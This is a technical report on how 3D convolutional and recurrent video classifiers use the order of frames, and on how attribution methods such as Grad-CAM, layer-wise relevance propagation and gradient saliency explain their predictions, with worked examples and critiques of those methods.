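# Explaining how event sequences shape the predictions of recurrent and 3D convolutional video models

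## How 3D convolutions and recurrent layers process a video

A video classifier is a neural network that gives a short video one label from a fixed list, such as "opening something" or "playing violin". Explaining one of its predictions means tracing the label back to the parts of the video that produced it. This includes finding which frames the network used and whether it used their order. The answer depends on how the network handles time, and this report covers two designs that handle it differently. A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over height, width and time together. A recurrent network processes the frames one after another, updating a summary as it goes. Most experiments on explaining these two designs date from 2018 to 2022.

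Suppose that in one clip a hand pushes a cup across a table from left to right, and in another clip from right to left. Without their order, the frames of the two clips would be nearly the same. *Retro-Actions* (Price and Damen, 2019) gives the similar example of someone opening or closing a jar, where the frames also look alike without their order. An explanation of the prediction "left to right" that only marks the frames containing the cup would therefore fit the other clip just as well. If the network used the order of the cup's positions, the explanation should show that the cup was on the left before it was on the right.

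A pushing hand is usually behind the object, so a single frame can show which way the object is moving. Motion blur may also show the direction. When Price and Damen trained a network on reversed clips in place of real ones for some classes, it confused "turning the camera right" with "turning the camera left", and they suspected that it was relying on the blur in single frames. A network can therefore get the direction right without using the order of the frames, and a good explanation would reveal this.

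### Two datasets

Clips like these come from Something-Something V2, the usual dataset for testing whether models use the order of events. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first version, which has 108,499 videos of two to six seconds. Crowdworkers filmed templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" with objects of their own choice. Because the objects vary so much, it is hard to predict the label from the object alone. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) used the second version, which has 174 action classes, for classification and captioning. Qualcomm, the chip maker that now distributes the second version, lists 220,847 videos at 12 frames per second on its page *Something-Something v. 2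 Dataset*, including 3,442 of "Pushing something from left to right" and 3,195 of "Pushing something from right to left".

Price and Damen examined how playing a video backwards would change its label for each of the dataset's 174 classes. In 32 classes, the label becomes another label in the dataset, as when "opening" becomes "closing". Another 34 classes keep their label. Of the rest, 28 become believable actions that the dataset has no label for, and 80 look unreal, with dropped objects rising off the floor, for example. The 32 classes are the cleanest test of whether a network uses frame order, because a network without access to order can only guess between the two labels if no single frame gives the answer away. Other classes may change meaning when reversed but still be easy to recognise from one frame.

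Kinetics-400, the usual contrast, is a set of 306,245 YouTube clips, each about ten seconds long, in 400 classes of human action (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017, *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*). Some classes, such as different swimming strokes, can be told apart only by following the movement over time, while others depend on the object, such as which wind instrument someone is playing. The selection method probably favoured the second kind. Kay and colleagues ran still-image classifiers over the frames of candidate videos and cut clips around the strongest responses, so a clip was more likely to be selected if a single frame already looked like the action. Human annotators then checked the clips.

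### From a video to a class score

These networks rarely process a whole video. A sampling step picks a fixed number of frames, often 8 to 32, called a clip. *VICTOR* (2025), a paper on auditing video datasets, lists uniform, random and dense sampling as the common choices. In *Interpreting video features* (2020), Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues spread 16 frames over each Something-Something video regardless of its length. This keeps about one in three frames of a four-second video at 12 frames per second. Dense sampling takes neighbouring frames instead, so 16 frames at 25 frames per second cover about two thirds of a second.

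An event that fell between two sampled frames cannot have influenced the prediction, so it cannot be part of the explanation. The time between sampled frames also matters when explaining the order of events, because under uniform sampling a gap of three frames lasts under a second in a short video and nearly two seconds in a ten-second one.

From the clip the network computes one number per class. The raw number is the logit, z. A normalising step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

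pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score in an explanation, but they can behave differently. Suppose changing one frame raises the logit for "right to left" and leaves the logit for "left to right" unchanged. The probability of "left to right" still drops, so the frame matters to that label when the score is the probability but not when it is the logit.

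### 3D convolution

A convolution computes a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood and repeats it, with the same weights, at every position. In a 3D convolution the neighbourhood extends over time as well as over the image. For a filter w, the output at time t and image position (i, j) is

y(t, i, j) = b + Σ w(c, a, u, v) · x(c, t + a, i + u, j + v)

where the sum runs over the input channels c (the three colours, in the first layer), the time offsets a and the spatial offsets u and v, and b is a constant. Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Factorization of 3D Convolutional Kernels*, describe such a filter as a stack of 2D slices, one per time step. Because the weights stay the same as the filter slides, an action that starts a few frames later gives the same response a few frames later. That helps, since actions seldom have a sharp beginning or end.

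Whether a 3D convolution registers the order of frames depends on the weights it learns in training. For one pixel over three frames, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 outputs 2 if the brightness goes 0, 1, 2, and −2 if the frames are reversed. A filter with the weights 1, 1 and 1 outputs 3 in both cases. The first filter responds to motion, a change between nearby frames, but it cannot detect the order of two events that are two seconds apart.

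The standard early network of this type is C3D, from 2015. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues first compared smaller networks whose filters spanned 1, 3, 5 or 7 time steps. Length 3 did best, and length 1, which amounts to treating every frame as a separate photograph, did clearly worst. They also point out that if one stacks the frames as extra channels of a single image and applies an ordinary 2D convolution, the first layer outputs a flat image, leaving no time axis for later layers to work on.

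How far back and forward can one value in the network reach? Its temporal receptive field is the span of input frames that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a closed formula that holds for each dimension separately, and so for time. With kernel length kₗ and stride sₗ (the step by which the filter moves) in layer l, the span is

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

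that is, 1 plus the sum over layers of (kernel length minus 1) times the product of all earlier strides. Five layers of kernel length 3 and stride 1 give 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 frames. In a 16-frame clip, no single value at that depth can depend on both the first frame and the last.

Strides widen the receptive field quickly. The first five convolution layers of C3D also have kernel length 3, but two pooling steps between them each halve the number of time positions, so the formula gives 24 frames, more than the whole clip. This span is only an upper limit on how many frames can affect the output value, and a frame inside it may have almost no influence. In the plain five-layer case, each outermost frame of the 11 connects to the output value through a single chain of weights along the time axis, while the middle frame connects through 51.

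Pooling over time replaces neighbouring values with a single value, usually their maximum or average. If a filter responds with 0.2 at one time step and 0.9 at the next, max pooling passes on 0.9, as it would if the order were reversed. It discards the weaker value and the exact time of the stronger one. The direction of motion can survive because filters in earlier layers have already compared neighbouring frames. Tran and colleagues did not pool over time in their first pooling layer, to avoid merging frames too early.

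Deeper layers lose more temporal resolution. *Recurrent Convolutions for Causal 3D CNNs* (Singh and Cuzzolin, 2018) lists the layer sizes of an 18-layer version of I3D, another widely used 3D convolutional network. This version reduces 16 frames to 8 time positions, then 4, then 2. An explanation computed from the last of these layers therefore has only two time positions to cover all 16 frames.

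Many networks end by averaging over the remaining time positions. If each position covers only 11 frames of a much longer clip, the average can reflect order within a stretch of 11 frames but hardly any order beyond it. If two long events are swapped, the network computes the same values in a different order, except in the windows at the joins and edges, so the average stays nearly the same.

### Recurrent layers

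A recurrent network has no window. It keeps a hidden state h, a set of numbers that it updates at each frame x from the previous state and the new frame:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A recurrent layer's state after frame t can depend on every frame up to t but on no later frame. Mänttäri and colleagues explain that a 3D convolution treats time as a third axis of space and handles past and future alike, while recurrence passes information only forward in time.

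A recurrent layer can be insensitive to the order of frames. In the simplest update, hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ, setting A = 1 makes the final state the sum of B·x over all frames, which is the same for every ordering of the clip. With A = 0.5, the last frame counts fully, the one before it by half, and the one before that by a quarter, so order matters, but mostly because late frames outweigh early ones.

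That fading is a practical problem when the evidence comes early. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, deals with it by adding a memory cell c and three gates, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the new frame and the last hidden state. In the notation of Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, slightly simplified, with ⊙ for multiplication element by element:

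cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here z is the candidate content from the new frame (not a logit). The input gate i sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell passes to the hidden state. If a forget gate stays at 0.9, content written at frame 1 of a 16-frame clip retains about 21% of its strength at the end. If the gate stays at 0.5, the content retains 0.003%. The original LSTM had no forget gate. After 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, Greff and colleagues found that the forget gate and the output activation (the tanh in the second line) were the two most critical parts of the design.

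An ordinary LSTM takes a vector, so using it on video requires flattening each frame or its features into a list, which loses the layout of the image. The ConvLSTM, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015) designed in *Convolutional LSTM Network* to forecast rainfall from radar maps, keeps that layout. It has the same gates as an LSTM but replaces the matrix products inside them with convolutions, so the cell and the hidden state become grids with rows and columns. The state at each grid point then depends on nearby parts of the new frame and the previous state.

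The size of that neighbourhood, set by the kernel, limits how far something can move between two frames if the layer is to follow it. Shi and colleagues tested this on synthetic videos of drifting handwritten digits. Two-layer networks with 5×5 kernels on the hidden state had a prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) of 3,734. With 1×1 kernels, which stop information from moving across the grid between states, the error was 4,783, even though these networks had slightly more weights and a wider kernel on the input.

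Selective state-space models are a recent recurrent design in which the coefficients of the state update depend on the input. For a given clip, those coefficients are fixed and the update is linear. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses this linearity to split the final state exactly into contributions from each part of the video.

Video transformers, which let all parts of a clip interact directly through attention, have since overtaken both designs. *Brain-Aligned Multi-Stream Video Transformers with Sparse Self-Selection* (2026) attributes the best results on Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2 to large self-supervised models, most of them transformers. 3D convolutions remain in use in compact recognition networks for mobile devices, which *CoDAT* (2026) surveys, and in the decoders of current video generators, whose speed is the subject of *Cache-Aware Conv3D Lowering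 Across Embedded World-Model Decoders* (2026). Recurrence has partly returned. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) reports a recurrent network built from transformer parts that is competitive with leading video models and whose computation grows only linearly with video length.

### What a score for each frame leaves open

The most common explanation for these networks is a frame attribution, which gives each frame of the clip a number for how much it raised or lowered a class score. These numbers indicate which frames mattered, but generally not whether their order mattered.

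Two models can both give a score of 1 for "opening" to a two-frame clip that shows "jar shut" and then "jar open", but for different reasons. The order model gives 1 only if "shut" comes before "open", and 0 otherwise. The content model adds 0.5 for each of the two pictures, wherever it appears. Removing either frame lowers the order model's score by 1 and the content model's by 0.5. If the score is divided between the frames in proportion to these drops, each frame gets half under both models, so the two attributions are identical. Detecting sensitivity to order requires a test that changes the order, such as playing the clip backwards, which lowers the order model's score to 0 and leaves the content model's at 1.

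When two frames that are twelve frames apart both have high scores, the network may have connected them, or each may have contributed separately. In a 3D convolutional network, the receptive field rules out some connections. If each value covers 11 frames and the network only averages afterwards, it cannot have related two events twelve frames apart. A recurrent network has no such limit, because its hidden state can in principle link the first frame to the last. Whether it did so for a given clip depends on what the gates let through.

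## Tracing a prediction back to frames in 3D convolutional networks

Most methods for computing frame attributions in 3D convolutional networks come from image classification and need almost no changes for video. They work backwards from the class score, either to the pixels or to a late layer whose values they then upsample to the size of the clip. The drawback is that they give each pixel a single number, which doesn't distinguish whether the pixel mattered for what it showed or for how it differed from the previous frame. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) made this point in an early survey of the field, *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*.

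### The gradient of a class score

The gradient ∂F/∂x is the derivative of the class score F with respect to each pixel value x. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe it as the effect of changing each input value within a small neighbourhood of the input. Squaring the derivatives and summing them over a frame gives one number per frame. This method, called sensitivity analysis, explains how the score varies more than why it is as high as it is, as Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) note in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions*.

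The difference matters when a clip contains more evidence than the network needs. Suppose the score is min(1, e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ measure the evidence in two frames and both equal 1. Changing either one slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though the score would be 0 without the two frames.

Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a black clip, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. If the evidence in both frames grows from 0 to 1 along the path, each frame's gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 afterwards, so each frame gets 0.5 and the total equals the score.

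The effect of frame order is harder to study with the raw gradient, which measures how the prediction responds to tiny pixel changes. Reversing a clip changes most of the moving pixels at once and by large amounts, so the gradient is a poor guide to how reversal would affect the prediction.

### Grad-CAM over time

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. In the version for video that Mänttäri and colleagues used, one first runs the clip through the network and records the layer's activations Aₖ(t, i, j) for each filter k, time step t and position (i, j). The next step takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation and averages it over space, separately at each time step:

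wₖₜ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aₖ(t, i, j)

where Z is a normalising constant. These weights then combine the filters into one map, in which negative values become zero:

L(t, i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖₜ · Aₖ(t, i, j))

Finally, one upsamples the map to the size of the original frames. For example, suppose two filters have weights 0.5 and −0.2 at both time steps. At some position, their activations are 2 and 1 at the first step and 0.5 and 3 at the second. The weighted sums are 0.8 and −0.35, and negative sums are set to 0, so the map shows 0.8 and then 0.

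Dropping the negative values removes areas that probably belong to other classes, but it also makes a frame that lowered the score look the same as a frame that had no effect. Averaging over space can hide evidence too. Suppose a filter detects a hand, and at the last time step a response on the right side of the image raises the score for "left to right" while a response on the left lowers it equally. The average gradient is zero, so the filter contributes nothing to the explanation, even though the position of the hand was the evidence.

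The timing is coarse, since the standard I3D network has only two time steps left for 16 frames at that depth. Upsampling turns each pair of values into a smooth series of 16, but it adds no information. In *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020) faced the same limit with C3D, whose last convolutional map also has two time steps for 16 frames. Mänttäri and colleagues reduced the temporal strides of two I3D layers, which left eight time steps instead of two. They trained this version from scratch, so their maps describe the altered network rather than the standard one.

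A time step in a late layer also mixes all the frames in its temporal receptive field. The receptive field formula gives 68 frames for the last convolutional layer of C3D, so each of the layer's two time steps can depend on the whole clip. The decisive evidence behind a high value at the first step could therefore be in frame 14. Stretching the map over the clip assumes that each step mostly reflects the frames nearest to it. This is plausible because those frames have the most connections to that step, but the map does not confirm it.

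*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) multiplies each activation map of the last convolutional layer by the weight that connects it to the class, instead of using gradients. It leaves out maps whose weight is below a threshold, adds up the rest and interpolates the result to the size of the clip. In a network that averages over all positions before a linear output layer, this is close to Grad-CAM, because the gradient of the logit is then the same weight up to a constant factor.

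Their examples have the same problem with timing. In a clip of someone opening a door, the values stayed high where the door had been after it moved out of the picture. A late time step would produce this result if its receptive field still included the earlier frames. In a clip of stirring, the map for a 2D network marked every frame, while the map for a 3D network marked only some. Stergiou and colleagues conclude that the 3D network relies on motion, but the map is not enough to show this, since a 3D network that responded to the appearance of a few distinctive frames could produce a similar one.

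*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applied Grad-CAM to a video transformer trained on Kinetics-400. For "playing tennis", Grad-CAM highlighted the moving rackets in one clip and the court but not the players in another.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the score itself backwards. The output neuron of the chosen class starts with its logit as its relevance. Each neuron j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight from i to j when that is positive and 0 otherwise, the rule most common in the video studies is

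Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₘ aₘ·wₘⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

A neuron with relevance 6 whose inputs contributed 2, 1 and −1 passes 4, 2 and 0 back to them. Pooling layers divide relevance in proportion to the activations in the pool, and the first layer uses a special rule that accounts for the range of pixel values. Deep Taylor decomposition, often mentioned alongside LRP, derives such rules from Taylor expansions.

Every neuron hands on as much relevance as it received, so the relevance of all pixels adds up to the logit. This is the conservation property, and it makes a frame attribution easy to compute. Anders and colleagues add up the relevance of all pixels p in frame t:

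Rₜ = Σₚ Rₚ,ₜ

Under conservation, a frame with a relevance of 3 accounts for a quarter of a logit of 12. But conservation alone doesn't make an explanation meaningful, since giving each of 16 frames one sixteenth of the logit would also satisfy it. Hiley and colleagues mention in their survey that the inventors of LRP acknowledged that meaningless explanations can meet its conditions.

The positive-only rule is particularly poorly suited to motion. If the motion filter with weights −1, 0 and +1 is applied to hidden-layer activations of 1, 2 and 3, its output is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2, and the rule assigns all of it to the third step. A variant that keeps negative contributions would assign −1 to the first step and +3 to the third, which at least shows that the first step contributed.

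Much of the relevance may also have nothing to do with the chosen class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) found that LRP maps of deep image networks hardly depend on the class being explained. Such maps would be useless for explaining a choice between labels such as "left to right" and "right to left". Fan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models*, therefore used a contrastive variant. They repeated the propagation with the signs of the class's last-layer weights flipped, which traces the evidence against the class, and kept only the positive part of the difference.

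Methods of this type are still used. In *Expresso-AI*, Moreno, Alghowinem and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the severity of depression from videos of faces. They used DeepLIFT to explain a 50-layer network that splits each 3D convolution into a spatial and a temporal one. DeepLIFT is a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They then summed the relevance within each of 16 frames and identified the frames with the highest and lowest totals. The relevance adds up to the difference between the output for the clip and the output for the reference, so the frame scores depend on the reference chosen.

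### Relevance at the edges of a clip

To look for patterns across many clips, Anders and colleagues used LRP to explain a C3D network's predictions for 1,000 test videos, using 16 frames from each. The network had been trained on Sports-1M, a set of about a million sports videos in 487 classes. For each clip, they computed each frame's share of the total relevance, which would be 6.25% if relevance were spread evenly. In the curve they fitted to the averages, the first and last frames each have a share of roughly 9%, and the middle frames have roughly 4% each. They call this pattern the border effect.

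The architecture alone does not explain why frames near the start and end of the clip have larger shares. In an untrained copy of the network, the middle frames had the larger shares, as expected from their denser connections to the output. Sensitivity analysis of the trained network also gave more weight to frames near the start and end.

Anders and colleagues suggest that the network is compensating for its short clips by looking beyond them. If so, the effect should be weaker for clips that span more of the video. The researchers varied the step between sampled frames without retraining the network, and the effect did weaken as the step grew. A step of 2 also raised the share of videos with the true label among the top five predictions by about 1% over the baseline of 60%.

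Their smallest step was 1/16, which repeats one frame 16 times. Such a clip has no motion or order, yet the frames at either end still received more relevance. A high score for the first or last frame of an ordinary clip may therefore be partly due to its position. It is safer to compare a frame's share of relevance with the average for its position than with the equal share of 6.25%.

They also report a "lookahead effect", in which the last frames receive more relevance than the first. It was strongest for clips from the start of a video, where title screens are common. This effect is less certain because sensitivity analysis showed the opposite trend.

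### Separating motion from appearance

Can one split a relevance map into a part due to appearance and a part due to motion? Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, tried to do so with a C3D network fine-tuned on UCF-101, a set of action videos. They repeated each frame until it filled a whole clip, which removes all motion, and explained the same class for this still clip. They took the result as the frame's spatial relevance and subtracted it from the frame's relevance in the original clip:

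temporal relevance = relevance in the original clip − relevance in the still clip

In a clip of pull-ups, the original map marked most of the scene. After the subtraction, positive relevance remained mainly on the man's head and torso at the highest and lowest points of the exercise, while the metal frame and a watermark became negative. In a tennis serve, the ball and the player's upper body stood out.

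The subtraction is hard to justify, even though these maps look sensible. It would work if the network added separate scores for appearance and motion. But if the network multiplies them, a moving racket counts only if it looks like a racket. The still clip then scores 0, so the subtraction labels everything as temporal, although appearance was just as necessary.

A still clip also lacks the content of the other frames. In the earlier jar example, the content model gives each frame of the clip "shut, open" 0.5. The still clip "shut, shut" scores 0.5 in total, or 0.25 per copy, so the subtraction leaves 0.25 of "temporal" relevance even though the model uses neither motion nor order.

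Still clips are also unlike the network's training videos. Given still clips made from four frames of the pull-ups video, the network classified one as wall push-ups, one as golf swing, and two as clean and jerk. When the network classifies a still clip as a golf swing, subtracting that clip's explanation for "pull-ups" may remove something other than the role of appearance in the original clip. Hiley and colleagues call the method an approximation and say that the two parts are not true fractions of the original relevance.

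In their 2020 paper, Hiley and colleagues repeated several of these criticisms and added that the amount of computation grows with the number of frames. Their replacement, selective relevance, needs no still clips. It applies an edge filter along the time axis of the relevance map and keeps only the places where relevance changes sharply. They tested it on 1,010 UCF-101 videos by measuring what share of the marked area was moving according to optical flow, an estimate of how pixels move between frames. That share rose from 28% to 41% for deep Taylor maps and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM.

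Only about 10% of the relevance in the deep Taylor maps remained after filtering, and 3% in the Grad-CAM maps. Hiley and colleagues conclude that the network relied heavily on static context. The Grad-CAM figure is weak support for this, because a map stretched from two time steps can hardly change sharply between frames. The deep Taylor figure is not conclusive either, because relevance can stay constant on a steadily moving object even when the network uses its movement, and it can change on a stationary object. Optical flow shows where things moved in the video, but the network may not have used that movement.

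Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, address the same problem by changing the input, using two masks learned for each clip. One marks the pixels that must stay sharp to keep the prediction, and the other marks the frames that must stay. The method replaces each dropped frame with a copy of the nearest kept one. On most of their tests, removing what the masks marked lowered the network's confidence more than removing what competing methods marked.

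The separation is still imperfect. For networks with separate outputs for the object and the action, both outputs influenced each mask about equally. Something-Something V2 has no such split, so Vasu and colleagues steered its frame mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow, which assumes in advance which frames matter. Freezing frames also removes motion, so the mask does not separately test the order of longer events.

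### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. To check for this, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputing the map at each stage. This makes the predictions worthless, so a map that depends on the learned weights should change.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests on image classifiers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar images.

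Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that LRP with the positive-only rule also fails, because each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend to give the same result whatever they start from. Suppose two classes each begin with all their relevance on one of two neurons, and every layer passes 60% to the neuron on the same side and 40% to the other. The first class has a split of 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. The second has 40/60, 48/52 and 49.6/50.4, so after three layers the two explanations are almost identical.

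On a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two animals were practically the same. Common settings of LRP that allow some negative relevance had the same weakness, but DeepLIFT did not. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain why the failing maps still look good by proving that, in a sufficiently wide random network with one hidden layer, such methods approximately reproduce the input image.

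This casts doubt on the frame scores in the video studies that used the positive-only rule. Those scores may mostly reflect the early layers, which respond to edges and brief motion, and barely depend on the last layers, which separate the classes. The border effect is better supported, because it also appeared in the gradient-based analysis and was absent from the untrained network.

Failing the randomisation check does not prove that a method is unfaithful. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradient methods when they covered up the marked regions and measured the effect on the prediction. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass,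 no set of weights above them can make it affect the prediction, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape after the upper layers are randomised. The result of the check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient fared equally well.

Passing the weight-randomisation check proves even less, since Binder and colleagues showed that maps of random noise score excellently because they never resemble each other, whatever happens to the weights. For video, *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) applied the check to a method that covers moving regions, using a 3D residual network, and randomisation destroyed the maps. This shows that the method does not work like an edge detector, but not that its maps mark the right frames.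 Mänttäri and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because it passed the check, but the check does not test how precisely a map locates evidence in time, and Grad-CAM's timing is coarse. Randomising the weights also disrupts a network's responses to content, motion and order together, so a change in the map does not show which of them the map reflected.

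## Tracing a prediction back to frames in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, early frames can influence the prediction only through the hidden state, so an explanation has to follow that state back through every update. A version with single numbers shows how this works and what it can miss:

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is what frame t adds, and the gate aₜ sets how much of the old state stays. Suppose three frames add 4, 2 and 1, and every gate is 0.5. The state is 4 after the first frame, 4 after the second and 3 after the third. By then the gates have halved the first frame's 4 twice and the second frame's 2 once, so each frame contributes 1 to the final state.

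In LSTMs and similar networks, however, the gates depend on the frames. Suppose frame 2 sets its own gate to 0, perhaps because it shows a cut to a new scene. The final state falls to 2. Frame 1 now contributes 0, while frames 2 and 3 still contribute 1 each. These contributions add up to the final state, but they don't show that frame 2 also erased the 1 that frame 1 would have contributed. If frame 2 were replaced with a blank frame that added nothing and left the gate at 0.5, the final state would still be 2.

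Many methods for recurrent networks hold the gates fixed at the values they had for the clip. This makes the update linear and the scores easy to compute, but the scores leave out each frame's effect on the gates. That omission matters for explaining order, because a score of 0 can mean either that a frame had nothing to add or that a later frame erased what it added. For example, frame 1 would have contributed 2 instead of 0 if it had come just after frame 2 instead of just before it.

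### Relevance propagation through the gates of an LSTM

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. That works for sums, but an LSTM also multiplies neurons together, and a product has no obvious shares. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for this case. In each product, one factor is a gate between 0 and 1 and the other is the source, which carries the content. The source gets all the relevance:

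R(gate) = 0, R(source) = R(product)

They reason that the gate already determined the size of the product in the forward pass, and therefore how much relevance the product receives. Suppose a forget gate of 0.5 reduces an old cell value of 8 to 4, and the new frame adds 2. If the cell's relevance is 6, the old content gets 4 and the new content gets 2. With a forget gate of 0.25, the cell would hold 4, and each part would get 2. The gate's value affects how relevance is divided, but the frame that set the gate receives no relevance for setting it. In the three-frame example, this rule gives the same scores as holding the gates fixed.

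Arras and colleagues tested the rule on text, with a pair of LSTMs that read film reviews in opposite directions and rate them on a five-point scale. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the effect on accuracy. For sentences the model had rated correctly, deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered accuracy more than deleting words at random or by squared gradient. For sentences it had rated wrongly, deleting the words with the lowest relevance corrected the most ratings. The squared gradient did worse than random deletion here, since it is never negative and cannot mark evidence against a class.

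For the label "very negative", the word "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" but positive relevance before "worth". A recurrent network's explanation can therefore change with the surrounding words even when the gates receive no relevance, but the score of "n't" does not show which other word caused the change.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) later compared several explanation methods for LSTMs in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, using a toy arithmetic task as a sanity check. This kind of check isn't possible with real videos, because nobody knows in advance which scores the frames should get. Researchers have often tested instead whether the highest scores fall on the frames that show the action.

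### Excitation backprop for video

In *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017) traced predictions back to frames in a network that runs an image classifier on each frame and feeds the resulting features to an LSTM. Their method starts with a probability of 1 on the chosen class and passes it back through the LSTM's time steps, then down through the image classifier at each frame. Each neuron divides its probability among the neurons that feed it, in the same way as in the positive-only relevance rule. This requires activations that are never negative, but the tanh functions in an LSTM can output negative values, so Bargal and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which turns negative values into 0. They report similar accuracy, but their explanations describe this altered network rather than a standard LSTM.

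The method then rescales the values to sum to 1 over the whole clip. A contrastive version repeats the procedure with the signs of the class's weights flipped, rescales again, and subtracts the new values from the first set. Each frame's attribution is the sum of its remaining values.

Because both sets of values add up to 1, the contrastive frame scores always add up to 0. Suppose four frames have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the class, and 0.25 each after the sign flip. Their scores are 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. The last two scores are negative even though those frames had positive shares for the class. A negative score means that a frame supports the class less than other frames in the clip do, which doesn't necessarily make it evidence against the class.

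To test how well the method locates an action in time, Bargal and colleagues inserted part of one UCF-101 action video into another and used the method to find it within 128 frames. They counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the true stretch by at least half. When the stretch was 65 frames long and the method was given its length, the contrastive version had a mean average precision of 73.5%, compared with 47.7% for a baseline that used the LSTM's class probability at each step. For stretches of 11 frames, the figures were 15.5% and 8.5%.

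The advantage disappeared on real, untrimmed videos from the THUMOS14 dataset. The frame with the highest contrastive score fell inside the annotated action 65.1% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the frame with the highest class probability and 57.3% for a random frame. Combining the two signals gave 77.4%, so they must often have failed on different actions.

The location of the action is also an imperfect guide to what the network used. In a separate test within frames, the non-contrastive version pointed to the person performing the action in 61.5% of cases and the contrastive version in 39.1%. The contrastive maps often marked the waves instead of the surfer, or the hoop instead of the basketball player. Those features may well be what separates the classes, and if so, the lower figure is only weak evidence against the explanation. The spliced videos are also an imperfect test, because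 two UCF-101 videos usually show different scenes and a network that recognised only the scenery could also find the join. None of these experiments required the network to use the order of events.

### Why early frames fade

Gradient-based scores have another problem in recurrent networks. In the simple update, the gradient of the final state with respect to uₜ is the product of all later gates, so it shrinks for earlier frames at the same rate as their content fades from the state.

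Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the same effect in LSTMs. The chain rule gives

∂h_T/∂xₜ = (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) · … · (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

When the terms that pass through the recurrent weights are negligible, each factor between hidden states can be approximated as o·(1 − tanh²(c))·f, where o is the output gate, c the memory cell and f the forget gate. These factors are below 1, so their product shrinks with every step. The approximation somewhat exaggerates this shrinkage because it applies the output gate at every step, while only the forget gates multiply along the memory cell's path from one step to the next.

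A fading gradient can be accurate. A network whose gates are all 0.5 depends mostly on late frames, and a faithful explanation should show this. The gradient is misleading only if it fades for frames that the network used.

Ismail and colleagues tested for this on synthetic series, not videos. Each series was random noise, with 100 features over 100 time steps. In a fixed block, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They then measured how well the gradient map overlapped with the absolute values of the series. Even a perfect map would score well below 1, because the measure also counts the noise.

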